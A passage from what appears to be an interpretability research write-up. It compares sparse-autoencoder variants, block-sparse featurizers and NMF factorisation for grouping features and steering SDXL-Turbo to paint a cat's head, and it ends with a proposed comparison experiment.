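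| Matryoshka SAE | New SAE with several reconstruction losses | Yes | Separate, narrower features | Change one feature at a time |
| Hierarchical SAE | New SAE, at little extra cost | Yes | One variant at a time | Keep the general feature and swap the variant |
| SAE++ | Two new SAEs trained together | Yes | Different features in a group | Change the whole group or one feature |
| Block-sparse featurizer | New model in place of the SAE | Yes | Continuous, in several dimensions | Move within the block; the axes have no fixed meaning |

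NMF takes by far the least computation if someone has already trained an SAE. With eight factors, one round of Lee and Seung's updates on Goodfire's mostly zero matrix takes about 1.4 million multiplications, so even 100 rounds take much less computation than generating the image. Every other method in the table needs a new fit to a large set of activations, and most need a new SAE.

A drawback of NMF is that each factor describes only one picture. A learned group has the same members in every picture, so it is easier to label once and test on many. But an NMF factor can fit an unusual cat more closely because it doesn't have to fit any other cat.

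NMF also makes small, deliberate edits easy because a user can re-weight labelled features one at a time. Blocks allow more variation, but the directions inside a block can rotate without changing what the block represents, so individual values have no natural labels. Fel and colleagues say that the axes of their steering grids are not interpretable, although neighbouring points give similar pictures.

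None of these studies compares learned groups with NMF factors from the same activations. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that joint training can improve groups of similar features, but painting a cat's head requires features that contribute different things. Block-sparse featurizers are the most promising alternative for such groups, since they reward directions that are useful together even when they are at right angles. One could train them on down.2.1 of SDXL-Turbo and compare how well a block, an NMF factor and the best single feature, scaled to equal length, paint a cat's head from an empty prompt.
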